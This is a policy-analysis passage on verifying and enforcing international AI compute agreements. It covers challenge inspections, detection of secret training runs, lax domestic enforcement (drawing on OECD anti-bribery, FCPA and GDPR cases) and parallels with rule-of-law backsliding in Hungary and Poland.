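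Inspectors who visit only declared sites can confirm that those sites are in order, but they learn little about the rest of the country. Pointing out this gap does not imply any suspicion of Saudi Arabia. In the example above, the inspectors' chance of detecting a secret project elsewhere would be close to zero, so a clean report would leave the 5% chance that one exists at about 5%. An AI regime with continuous monitoring at every declared data centre but no right to inspect anywhere else would have the same weakness. Its reports would probably be thorough, which could make them falsely reassuring.

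Challenge inspections are meant to catch undeclared training runs. Baker and colleagues propose using satellite images or public information to identify a suspicious site and then sending inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

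One likely reason is embarrassment. At the error rates above, about seven in ten inspections that followed a single alarm would find nothing, and the government that requested them would look foolish or hostile. A regime could reduce this embarrassment by giving every member a yearly quota of random inspections, so that a visit no longer implied an accusation. A more basic problem is that the draft agreement may let the host veto the inspection in the Executive Council. Both obstacles are political, which fits Panda's reading of nuclear history that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has.

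### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

The more optimistic researchers expect many imperfect detection methods to work well in combination. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) propose looking for hidden sites with satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and human intelligence. If each of these four methods had an independent 40% chance of finding a site, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* likewise concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" for an illicit operation to stay secret. Small sites are harder to find because they need less cooling, less power and fewer staff, which lowers the chances of all four methods at once.

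The AI Futures Project, which proposes a US–China agreement in Plan A, estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more cautious estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, with a central estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

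At half of peak speed, 1.5 million H100s would take about eight days to pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. So the AI Futures Project claims that a secret project would fall behind much larger open ones, not that a regime could prevent large secret runs. This is somewhat reassuring under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing, but much less so under the draft agreement, where everyone else has stopped.

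Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better monitoring necessarily makes an agreement easier to reach. His example is a US–China treaty under which both countries declare large training runs in advance. Monitors might check a declaration by asking about chip inventories, network traffic and the training itself, but the answers would also reveal to a rival how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Better software for finding violations makes this worse because it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

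Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He points to the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

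Daley's argument applies more to small undeclared sites than to large ones. Satellites can find most large data centres without the host government's permission, so searching for them gives that government little new to fear. Searches for smaller sites have to rely on electricity records, interviews and visits, all of which expose secrets. A regime that sets its limit at 16 chips would therefore face the problem Daley describes far more than one that sets it at 10,000, because it would need this extra access to enforce its limit. Daley does not estimate how strong the effect would be, and his main evidence comes from nuclear diplomacy.

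A backsliding member could also cite fear of spying as a respectable reason to turn inspectors away, and a sincere government might cite the same fear. Daley suggests that members test in advance what each monitoring method reveals beyond the information it is meant to collect, and let the inspected country check what the monitors kept. A government that had helped run those tests and accepted the results would struggle to justify later refusing inspectors who used the same method.

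## Rules left unenforced against domestic firms

Monitors can find a forbidden training run, but under both designs the developer's own government normally has to punish the firm. The draft agreement is especially vague about this step. Scher notes that it requires each party to prohibit and prevent the restricted research but has little detail on enforcement, although penalties could plausibly include prison. A government could therefore pass a severe law, accept every inspection, and still not punish its leading firm.

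Enforcement is lax when an authority that could act makes no proportionate response to a breach it knows about or could readily discover. A regulator that lacks the engineers or legal powers to act is not lax in this sense. Favourable treatment at the licensing stage is also a separate matter, because a firm with a waiver breaks no rule. A regulator that leaves incident reports unread is lax, even if it truthfully says it knew of no breach.

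### From complaint to penalty

Suppose a licensed developer trains a model with twice the compute it declared, an employee reports this to the regulator, and the regulator never opens a case. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because a complaint that isn't investigated leaves little public record. Regulators have to turn down weak complaints, so one refusal doesn't prove anything, but a country with large AI firms and no investigations would be suspicious.

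Even if the regulator opens a case, it can let the investigation stall. Delay is a particular problem in AI because a penalty imposed after four years may concern a model that nobody uses any more. A slow case is not always a sign of lax enforcement, though. US prosecutors closed a bribery investigation of the phone company TIGO Guatemala in 2018, reopened it in 2020 when they found new evidence, and settled it for $118.2 million in November 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026).

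The regulator could also finish the investigation and issue only a warning. That may be right for a first, minor breach, but a fifth warning for the same breach suggests the firm has nothing to fear. A small settlement can have the same effect. If the extra compute let the developer release its model four months early and earn another $300 million, a $20 million settlement would take less than 7% of the gain.

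Sometimes a minister tells the regulator to stop enforcing the rules against domestic firms, which is lawful in some countries. The evidence may be a letter, a resignation or a case that ends abruptly. A government can also be strict with foreign firms and lenient with its own. Its total number of fines would look adequate, so other members would need the figures broken down by the firms' home country.

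Leaving rules unenforced undoes the work of monitors, because a firm loses nothing when they find a breach and the state ignores it. Under the rule Parshall uses for deterrence, if monitors find 80% of breaches and the state penalises every one, a penalty worth a quarter of the firm's gain is enough to deter it. If the state penalises only a quarter of the breaches found, the firm's chance of being penalised drops to 20%, and the penalty has to be four times the gain.

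### Why a government would spare its own firm

The home state keeps most of the jobs, taxes and strategic advantage that a leading AI firm brings, while other countries share the risk. Suppose a breach is worth $10 billion to the home economy and carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the home state would bear 5% of that, its expected loss is $2.5 billion. Ignoring the breach therefore gives it an expected net gain of $7.5 billion, even though the world as a whole has an expected net loss of $40 billion.

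A large country has less reason to be lenient. One that would suffer a quarter of the damage has an expected loss of $12.5 billion, which is more than it gains. But its government would have to believe the 1% estimate, and the gain is visible now while the accident may never happen. The government may also expect a rival country's firm to take the business if it punishes its own.

### A treaty against sparing one's own firms

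Governments faced a similar temptation over bribery. When a firm bribes a foreign official to win a contract, its home country benefits from the work, while the corruption occurs in another country. The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has been in force since 1999 and obliges its 46 parties to treat such bribery as a crime. Under Article 5, each party investigates and prosecutes by its own rules, but must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest", relations with another state, or the identity of the people or firms involved.

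According to Brewster's *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, the treaty is specific about the duty to pass a law but does not set the resources a state must spend on enforcing it. A party can therefore have an excellent law and rarely enforce it.

The parties check each other through a Working Group on Bribery. Its evaluators visit a country, talk to officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and publish a report with recommendations. The group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto the findings, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. If a country does too little, the group can issue a press release or send a mission to meet senior officials, but it cannot impose a fine.

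The OECD Working Group on Bribery puts mostly polite pressure on its members. At its March 2025 meeting, it decided to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, judged Poland's action plan insufficient, and invited Denmark's ambassador to its next meeting because Danish reports were late, according to its *Public Summary Record* (2025). It also noted that Mexico had no foreign bribery investigations. Belga News Agency reported that Belgium had extended its time limits for bribery cases and made companies easier to prosecute, but had convicted only five individuals and sanctioned no companies since 2013.

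By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported any sanction. The number of individuals newly sanctioned fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026).

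A country with few exporters may have few bribes to find, so a record of zero does not prove that it is lax. But this is very unlikely to explain all sixteen. After 25 years, peer review has evidently not been enough to make every party enforce its law.

### Britain drops the BAE investigation

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating payments by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, in connection with sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism if the investigation continued. In December 2006 the office's director, Robert Wardle, ended the investigation. The attorney general told Parliament that commercial and economic interests had played no part in the decision.

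Campaigners challenged the decision in court and won in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling in July. The judges held that Wardle had discretion to put the danger to British lives ahead of the case. Wardle had said he would have decided the same way even if he had thought it breached Article 5, and the judges did not rule on what the article required.

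National security is not among the three considerations that Article 5 forbids, so a government can avoid the ban by citing security. In this case the security threat came from a foreign government that disliked the investigation, so it was hard to separate from relations with another state, which Article 5 does forbid considering. An AI regime would often face such claims, because a government could plausibly describe almost any frontier developer as vital to national security.

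The United States did prosecute BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements about its compliance with anti-bribery rules, among other things, and paid a fine of $400 million. In Britain it admitted an accounting offence over a radar sale to Tanzania and agreed to pay £30 million. Foreign prosecutors can sometimes make up for a lax home state, but only if the firm does enough business in their country.

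### The United States pauses enforcement

For years the United States was the convention's leading enforcer. Between September 2010 and July 2019 it convicted or sanctioned 174 companies and 115 individuals under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), and the Working Group commended it for this, according to the OECD's *With its strong enforcement record the United States confirms its leading role* (2020).

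On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to start no new FCPA investigations or enforcement actions for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review all existing ones. His order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement To Further American Economic and National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), gives as a reason that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". That is very close to the consideration Article 5 rules out.

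Other parties raised concerns at the Working Group's March meeting and invited the United States to report back in June. Some asked whether the order broke the convention, according to media reports cited in Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025). The International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reported that two former chairs of the group and others wrote to the attorney general that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes. They argued that a firm can refuse a bribe more easily if it can point to a law that its government enforces.

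The pause ended after four months with new *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). Prosecutors now have to consider whether a bribe helped drug cartels, harmed identifiable American companies, or threatened US national security. The department said it would not select cases by nationality. But under the second factor, a bribe that helps an American firm beat only foreign competitors would count for less than one that helps a foreign firm beat an American competitor. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* calls the use of economic and security interests in choosing cases a significant departure from past practice and contrasts it with Article 5.

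Gibson Dunn counted 96 FCPA enforcement actions during President Biden's term, or 24 a year. In 2025 there were eight, including two defendants whom prosecutors charged only with related offences. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also enforces the law, brought none. It had brought no new FCPA action by mid-July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

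The Justice Department also ended settlements with several companies early, including Honeywell and ABB, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). Prosecutors told defence lawyers by telephone whether an investigation of their client would continue. In Gibson Dunn's experience, they did not give detailed reasons.

Enforcement has not stopped. In the summer of 2026 the department reached a three-year settlement with the Scoular Company, an agricultural firm from Nebraska, and advertised for new prosecutors after three more announced they were leaving, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 October the department announced a guilty plea by a former aircraft-maintenance sales manager. But his case began more than a decade ago,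 so the plea is weak evidence that prosecutors are opening new cases.

The pause came close to open defection, because it was public and its stated reasons conflicted with Article 5. The period since June 2025 looks more like backsliding. The United States had met its duty well, but its enforcement has been lower for well over a year, while it remains a party and still answers to the Working Group. Because the law is unchanged and some cases continue, outsiders have to judge from enforcement figures and often unexplained decisions.

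In July 2026 the United States also imposed a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil, partly on the grounds that Brazil did too little to combat bribery and corruption. Trade penalties for lax enforcement are therefore possible, but a powerful member can impose them on others while its own enforcement declines. This is a risk for the IAIO design, which uses trade restrictions as its main sanction.

### Ireland and the technology companies

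The European Union gives other members more power over a lenient regulator. Under its data protection law, the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a multinational has its main EU base leads investigations into the company. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. None of these companies is Irish, but they bring Ireland jobs and a lot of tax, so Ireland has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a home state.

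The Irish regulator has to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In three prominent cases the penalty rose sharply.

| Case | Irish proposal | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
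| Meta, for Facebook's legal basis for personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, for sending Facebook users' data to the United States (May 2023) | An order to suspend transfers, with no fine | The order and a fine of €1.2 billion |

The first two fines were about four to eight times as large as Ireland had proposed. In its draft for the advertising case, Ireland had also accepted Meta's argument that it could process data for personalised advertising because this was part of its contract with users, but the board rejected that argument.

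The Irish regulator has a reasonable defence. It says its investigations take time because they have to survive appeals by companies with very good lawyers. It also reported issuing two thirds of the fines across Europe in 2022. In the data transfer case, only four of the 47 authorities objected to the lack of a fine, and the Irish regulator argued that adding one to the suspension order would be disproportionate. It had also done the investigative work behind the larger penalties.

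That defence is more convincing against the charge of doing nothing than against that of setting penalties too low, because part of the total comes from increases that other authorities forced. Still, all three disputes could reflect honest disagreements over law and proportionality, and none proves that Ireland meant to protect the companies. The cases are also better evidence of leniency than of backsliding, because the Irish regulator had no earlier record of stricter penalties under the GDPR.

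Other authorities can object to a draft decision, but they and the board have much less influence over a case that never produces one. In the advertising cases, the board also told Ireland to investigate Meta's data processing more widely. Ireland sued, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, and the EU's General Court rejected the claim in January 2025.

Later that year the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases. A deadline makes stalled cases visible, but it could also encourage hurried, lenient decisions. The EU had already gone further for the largest online platforms by making the European Commission their main supervisor under the Digital Services Act of 2022.

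An AI regime could copy the review of draft penalties. The IAIO would see what a national regulator proposed to do about a serious breach, and other members could object before the decision became final. The binding vote would be much harder to copy. EU states already accept a common court, but the United States and China would probably not let other countries set a fine for OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### Discretion or laxity?

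Prosecutors would object that no authority can punish every breach or should try to. They have limited staff, some evidence is weak, and a firm that reports its own mistake deserves better treatment than one that hides it. Self-reporting matters a great deal in AI because a developer will often be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous, and developers would report fewer incidents if every report led to the maximum fine.

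The US insurer Liberty Mutual, for example, told the Justice Department that its Indian branch had paid about $1.47 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks. The department declined to prosecute but made the company give up $4.7 million in profits, and praised it for disclosing the bribes and cooperating. The official commentary on Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention accepts prosecutors' discretion, provided that they use it on professional grounds and free of political influence.

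A lost case does not show lax enforcement either. Ramón Rovirosa, a businessman, was among the first defendants charged after the US pause. A jury convicted him in December 2025, but a judge acquitted him in April because prosecutors had not called the translators of important Spanish messages as witnesses. The department appealed. A regime that judged members by their conviction rates would penalise countries with independent courts.

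An authority can more easily defend a decision not to enforce a rule when it publishes its reasons. In May 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged scheme to bribe Indian officials. The judge, Nicholas Garaufis, found the explanation inadequate and ordered a fuller one. The department then argued that the matter was better left to India, and denied that Adani's proposal to invest $10 billion in the United States had influenced its decision. Adani said in an affidavit that he knew of no promises made in exchange for the dismissal.

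Because the department gave a reason, outsiders can test it by watching whether India investigates. But the judge could demand an explanation only because prosecutors had already filed charges. When prosecutors close an investigation before filing charges, usually nobody can demand one. Anderson writes in *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* that the reasons for outcomes since June 2025 are "not always immediately evident". An AI regulator could publish a short explanation, without technical details, whenever it closed a serious case.

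Another check is whether similar cases get similar treatment, though the cases have to be matched carefully. Liberty Mutual, an American company, paid $4.7 million without a prosecution, while TIGO Guatemala paid $118.2 million. But TIGO's case involved bribes to legislators, some of them funded with drug money according to prosecutors, and its parent company had been unable to cooperate fully when it first disclosed the bribes. The companies whose settlements ended early also included foreign ones, such as ABB, and Scoular is American. So there is only weak evidence that US prosecutors now spare domestic firms in particular, even though the guidelines would allow it.

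Comparing the treatment of domestic and foreign firms might be easier in AI, because many breaches will be measurable. If a domestic and a foreign developer each exceed their declared compute by half and report it a month late, but the regulator fines only the foreign one, it should be able to name a relevant difference between the two cases.

Patterns over several years are more informative than any single case. The number of FCPA actions varies a lot between presidencies even in normal times, with 126 in Barack Obama's second term, 164 in Donald Trump's first and 96 in Joe Biden's. Trump's total was the highest even though he had called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012, so what a leader says is a poor guide to what prosecutors do. Cases also take years, so each administration's total depends partly on investigations it inherited. A low figure for 2025 alone could result from the pause,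 but the pause will no longer explain enforcement that stays that low through 2027.

### Checking a rival's enforcement

It is still unclear how rival powers would check each other's enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states carry out their controls successfully. They leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after someone detects a violation. Much of the technical work on verification therefore does not cover enforcement, which is where a lax government would fail.

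The regime could keep a shared register of suspected breaches. International inspectors would number each one they found, and the home state would have to record what it did about it, when and why. The OECD Working Group on Bribery already keeps a list of cases, the Matrix, and in March 2025 its chair encouraged more countries to send in updates and new cases. But nobody knows how many bribes firms pay, so a party with few cases on the list can say that there was little to find. A state could not say that if AI inspectors had reported 30 serious breaches there in three years and it had penalised two.

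The Working Group's rule of consensus minus one would also help, because a member could not block a finding that it had failed to act on the register. The draft agreement's Executive Council might let the United States or China block such a finding against itself. The International Bar Association's *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* suggests that lawyers, academics and campaigners send evidence to the OECD at fixed times and in a common format, through organisations that can protect those who fear retaliation. A similar channel for AI would give engineers a way to report that their regulator had dropped a case.

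A register would work best for breaches at declared data centres, where foreign inspectors can see them. It would help much less with breaches of the research ban, because the evidence will often come from the home state's own police and research agency, and a government that does not want to punish a firm can also decide not to investigate it.

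## How far the five forms resemble rule-of-law erosion

An unfilled post, a waived licence condition or a dropped case does little harm by itself, but small changes like these can together do a lot of harm. In Hungary and Poland, elected governments removed checks on their own power piece by piece, mostly by lawful means, and their successors are still trying to repair the damage. Some of the five forms of backsliding on AI resemble this erosion much more closely than others. The closer the resemblance, the more other members could learn from these two countries about how backsliding starts and why it is hard to undo.

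### How lawful changes add up

Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, through new laws, referendums or friendly courts. Each change comes from a vote or an elected official, so the leader can present it as what the public wanted. Executive aggrandizement has become more common while coups and crude election fraud have become rarer. Bermeo cites strong evidence that coups declined partly because other governments now respond to them by cutting aid.

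Slow change is hard to fight. A new way of drawing election districts is too technical to provoke mass protests, and a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests. Bermeo adds that a bad purpose is often hard to prove, because healthy democracies also change their election and media laws. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) likewise argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, a study of sixteen cases, that small abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

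Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist who studies constitutions, explains how ordinary laws can combine to do harm. In *Hungary and the End of Politics*, an article for The Nation, she calls Hungary under Viktor Orbán a "Frankenstate", stitched together from normal rules that other EU countries use. Her *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* (2016) gives the example of election districts. Germany lets its districts differ greatly in size, but this does little harm because its party-list seats make the overall result proportional. Hungary allowed equally large differences and added an Italian rule that rewards the winning party. The result was one of the most disproportionate election systems in Europe, and the government could answer critics by pointing to Germany.

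Scheppele argued in a 2013 article, *The rule of law and the Frankenstate*, that governance checklists do not work. An inspector who checked only whether each Hungarian rule existed in some respectable democracy would have approved nearly all of them.

In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), she applies the same reasoning to leaders who use an election victory to dismantle a constitution by law. She and the legal scholar Laurent Pech proposed a definition of rule-of-law backsliding in 2017 and repeated it in *What is Rule of Law Backsliding?* (2018). It covers elected authorities who deliberately follow a plan to weaken, destroy or capture the checks on their power, so that their party can stay in office. This definition is narrower than the four conditions for backsliding on AI, which do not consider motive.

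### Hungary after 2010

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament. Parliament could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, so Fidesz could change any law. It adopted a new constitution in 2011 with no support from other parties.

The same year, Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges to 62. The longest-serving judges ran the lower courts, so this opened up nearly half of court presidencies, according to Scheppele. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the change unlawful in 2012. Fidesz also added judges to the Constitutional Court and gave it the job of hearing complaints from individuals. Critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it with a heavier workload. Fidesz took three years to gain control of the court. In 2013 it lifted the retirement age, which let five Constitutional Court judges it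 favoured stay.

New rules let Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority in the 2014 election with a smaller share of the vote. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracies, did not stop classing Hungary as a consolidated democracy until 2015, five years after the process began.

Fidesz also made its changes hard to repeal. According to the legal scholar Beáta Bakó, it used its two-thirds majority to write and amend the constitution, pass "cardinal laws" that only another two-thirds majority can change, and fill key posts. A successor with an ordinary majority would have had to govern within rules that Fidesz wrote.

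The successor, Péter Magyar's Tisza party, got more than that in April 2026, when it won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) reported that in July the party amended the constitution to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally, and that Sulyok signed the amendment himself. The amendment also makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, the age of the court's president at the time.

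Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the new government has a mandate to undo the damage but criticises its methods. The government gave the public five days to comment on the draft, and the retirement rule resembles the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. The government argued the matter was urgent and promised wider consultation on a new constitution.

### Poland after 2015

Poland's dispute over its Constitutional Tribunal began with the Civic Platform government, which later presented itself as the defender of the rule of law. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, recounts that in late 2015 the outgoing government rushed to fill five of the Tribunal's 15 seats. The incoming Law and Justice party refused to recognise any of the five judges and elected five of its own. The Tribunal ruled that three of the earlier appointments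 were lawful, which left room for only two of the new judges. Law and Justice ignored the ruling, and by the end of 2016 one of its nominees was president of the Tribunal.

In 2017 the party moved on to the ordinary courts. Parliament passed three bills on the judiciary, one of which gave the justice minister six months to dismiss the presidents of lower courts. After large street protests, the president vetoed the other two bills but signed that one. The minister used it to replace many court presidents. The government claimed to have borrowed its reforms from another EU member, which it did not name.

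Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but three years later the dispute over the courts continues. In early November 2026 the prime minister, Donald Tusk, urged the president to confirm new Constitutional Tribunal judges (Euronews, *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis*, 2026). Later that month the Supreme Court rejected the government's position on the Tribunal (Notes From Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026).

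On 30 November President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill meant to settle the status of judges whose appointments involved the judicial council that sat from 2018 to 2026. PCH24.pl's *Rządowe zmiany w sądach zawetowane* (2026) reports that he called it another step in the wrong direction. Szczerbiak warns that Poland could end up with two rival legal systems, in which people accept the authority only of judges appointed by their own side.

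Bermeo argued that opponents of slow backsliding can win back power as long as elections remain somewhat competitive, although she thought it especially hard for them to gather enough support. Opponents have since won elections in Poland and Hungary, but repairing the damage has been harder. Poland's government lacks the votes to override the president's vetoes, while Hungary's has enough votes to do almost anything, which worries people who want it to limit its own power.

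### Six features to test

The two histories share six features.

1. **Small steps.** The government changes one rule or fills one post at a time.
2. **Legal form.** The changes follow the country's own procedures, even if an international court later objects.
3. **Each step is defensible alone.** The government can give an innocent reason or point to another country that does the same.
4. **The steps weaken whoever would object,** such as a constitutional court.
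5. **Intent.** The government means to weaken the check.
6. **Reversal is costly,** even after the government loses power.

Frankenstate reasoning applies easily to AI licensing. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past four independent checks (the developer's own tests, an outside evaluator, the regulator's re-test and a security review), and each catches 70% of such models. All four miss only 0.8%. A government that dropped one check would raise that to 2.7%, and could defend the change by pointing to a well-run country that has only three. Dropping a second check would raise the figure to 9%, a third to 30%, and the last to 100%. Dropping the last check therefore lets through nearly forty times as many additional dangerous models as dropping the first, so other members should judge a proposed exemption by the checks that would remain.

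The fourth feature explains why a long series of steps can succeed. Suppose a government plans ten steps, and each has a 20% chance of being stopped by resistance. It would complete all ten only 11% of the time. If each success cut that chance by a quarter, because it left fewer people able to resist, the government would complete all ten about 45% of the time.

The table compares each form of AI backsliding with the six features. It has separate rows for undeclared runs that officials tolerate and those the state conducts itself.

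| Form | Small steps | Legal form | Defensible alone | Weakens objectors | Intent | Costly reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed-out regulator | Yes: posts fall vacant one by one | Yes: governments may set budgets | Yes: money is short elsewhere too | Yes: the regulator itself would object | Partly: neglect has the same effect | Partly: hiring takes years, but no law prevents it |
| Licensing that serves firms | Yes: one waiver at a time | Yes: officials have discretion | Yes: most waivers have a technical reason | Partly: managers overrule engineers who stay | Partly: the firm usually pushes for it | Yes: users depend on the licensed models |
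| Weaker compute reports | Yes: one definition at a time | Partly: false figures are illegal | Yes: exemptions can sound reasonable | Partly: outsiders lose data but can still count chips | Partly: some thresholds simply go out of date | Partly: definitions are easy to restore, old records are not |
| Undeclared runs that officials tolerate | Partly: each run is a distinct breach | No: the law requires a declaration | Partly: only near the threshold | Partly: honest officials learn to keep quiet | Partly: officials know, but ministers may not | Partly: declarations can resume, but the models exist |
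| Secret state runs | No: the state decides to build and hide a site | Partly: domestic law may allow them | No: the state denies that they exist | No: inspectors keep all their powers | Yes: the state plans them | Partly: the model is easy to copy and hide |
| Rules left unenforced | Yes: one dropped case at a time | Yes: prosecutors have discretion | Yes: most cases have some weakness | Partly: prosecutors leave and witnesses give up | Partly: some cases deserve to be dropped | Partly: new cases can start, but old evidence is lost |

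Each form gets one point for a yes and half a point for a partial match, up to a maximum of six. The hollowed-out regulator and captured licensing both score five, unenforced rules four and a half, compute reports four, tolerated runs two and a half, and secret state runs two. The ratings are judgments, and a half-point difference means little, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is wide.

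Hollowing is the only form that fully matches the fourth feature. A regulator with few engineers finds few faults, and a minister can then cite the lack of findings as a reason not to hire more. The government doesn't need to fill the vacant posts with loyalists, as Fidesz did in the courts, because leaving them empty weakens oversight just as much.

Captured licensing would leave a problem much like Poland's disputed judges. A reformed regulator would inherit years of licences that its predecessor should have refused. Revoking them all would disrupt the hospitals and banks that use the models, keeping them would leave dangerous models in service, and reviewing them one at a time could take years. The main difference is that a firm, rather than the ruling party, usually pushes for leniency, and the firm will still be there to lobby the next government if the party loses an election.

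The theory of autocratic legalism already covers unenforced rules. The political scientist Javier Corrales found that Hugo Chávez consolidated power in Venezuela by using the law, abusing it and declining to enforce it, according to the reference entry *Autocratic legalism*. The laws Chávez didn't enforce were the ones that stood in his way. A government that declines to enforce rules against its leading AI firm does something similar, though for the firm's benefit as well as its own.

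The comparison with rule-of-law erosion fits compute reports less well because others can check parts of a government's report against records kept by chip makers and exporting countries. Orbán's critics had no equivalent way to measure judicial independence.

A secret state run shows the clearest intent of the five forms but has almost none of the other features of rule-of-law erosion. Orbán changed Hungary's laws in public and defended each change, whereas a government with a hidden data centre has to deny the run. A secret run is more like cheating on an arms control treaty, and it calls for intelligence and challenge inspections more than reviews of budgets and appointments.

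### The comparison as an argument

Written out in full, the case for expecting AI regimes to erode in the same way has four premises:

1. Governments that had joined the EU weakened their courts by small, lawful steps, and other members struggled to stop them.
2. An AI regime would rely on national bodies that a government can weaken in a similar way.
3. Some governments would want to weaken them.
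4. The regime would have little hold over a member once it had joined.

If all four are true, some members of an AI regime will probably let their supervision erode, and the others will struggle to stop them.

### Most new members kept complying

The premise about the EU is true of Hungary and Poland, but they are only two of the eleven formerly communist countries that joined between 2004 and 2013. Scheppele and Pech write that EU institutions long assumed checks before accession would prevent backsliding. Many scholars feared instead that new members would stop complying once membership no longer depended on it.

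Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) tested that fear using the European Commission's records of suspected breaches of EU law. In their first four years of membership, virtually all of the new members from central and eastern Europe did better on this measure than virtually all of the old ones. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib's *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008) was less favourable. It followed three EU directives on working time and equal treatment in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, and found that all four countries tended to pass the required laws but enforce them poorly. It placed them in a "world of dead letters" with two older members, Ireland and Italy.

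The two findings are compatible, because the Commission can spot a missing law much more easily than it can spot an idle labour inspector. Both studies predate Orbán's 2010 victory, and neither measured judicial independence. The studies suggest that most members of an AI regime would keep passing the laws it required, and that shortfalls would appear first in enforcement.

*Rethinking Europe's "Rule of Law" and Enlargement Agenda* (Nicolaidis and Kleinfeld, 2012) criticised the EU for judging candidates by lists of laws and institutions. The same criticism would apply to the IAIO if it granted certificates on the basis of statutes. Trager and colleagues try to avoid this problem by judging enforcement on its results.

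### A regulator is easier to weaken than a court

A constitutional court can defend itself in ways that an AI regulator cannot. Poland's Tribunal ruled on the appointment of its own members, and Hungary's court held out for three years against a government that could rewrite the constitution. An AI regulator can't overturn a cut to its own budget. This makes backsliding on AI more likely, because a government could strip the regulator of money and staff in a year or two without any legal ingenuity. Repair would also be easier, because a new government could hire engineers without first having to decide who lawfully holds their posts.

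A stronger objection to the second premise is that some compliance with an AI regime can be measured physically. Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, but they have no instrument for measuring a judge's independence. A member would struggle to cut its reported compute by a third without somebody noticing. Measurement can't show whether a waiver was justified or why a prosecutor dropped a case, though, so it protects some duties much better than others.

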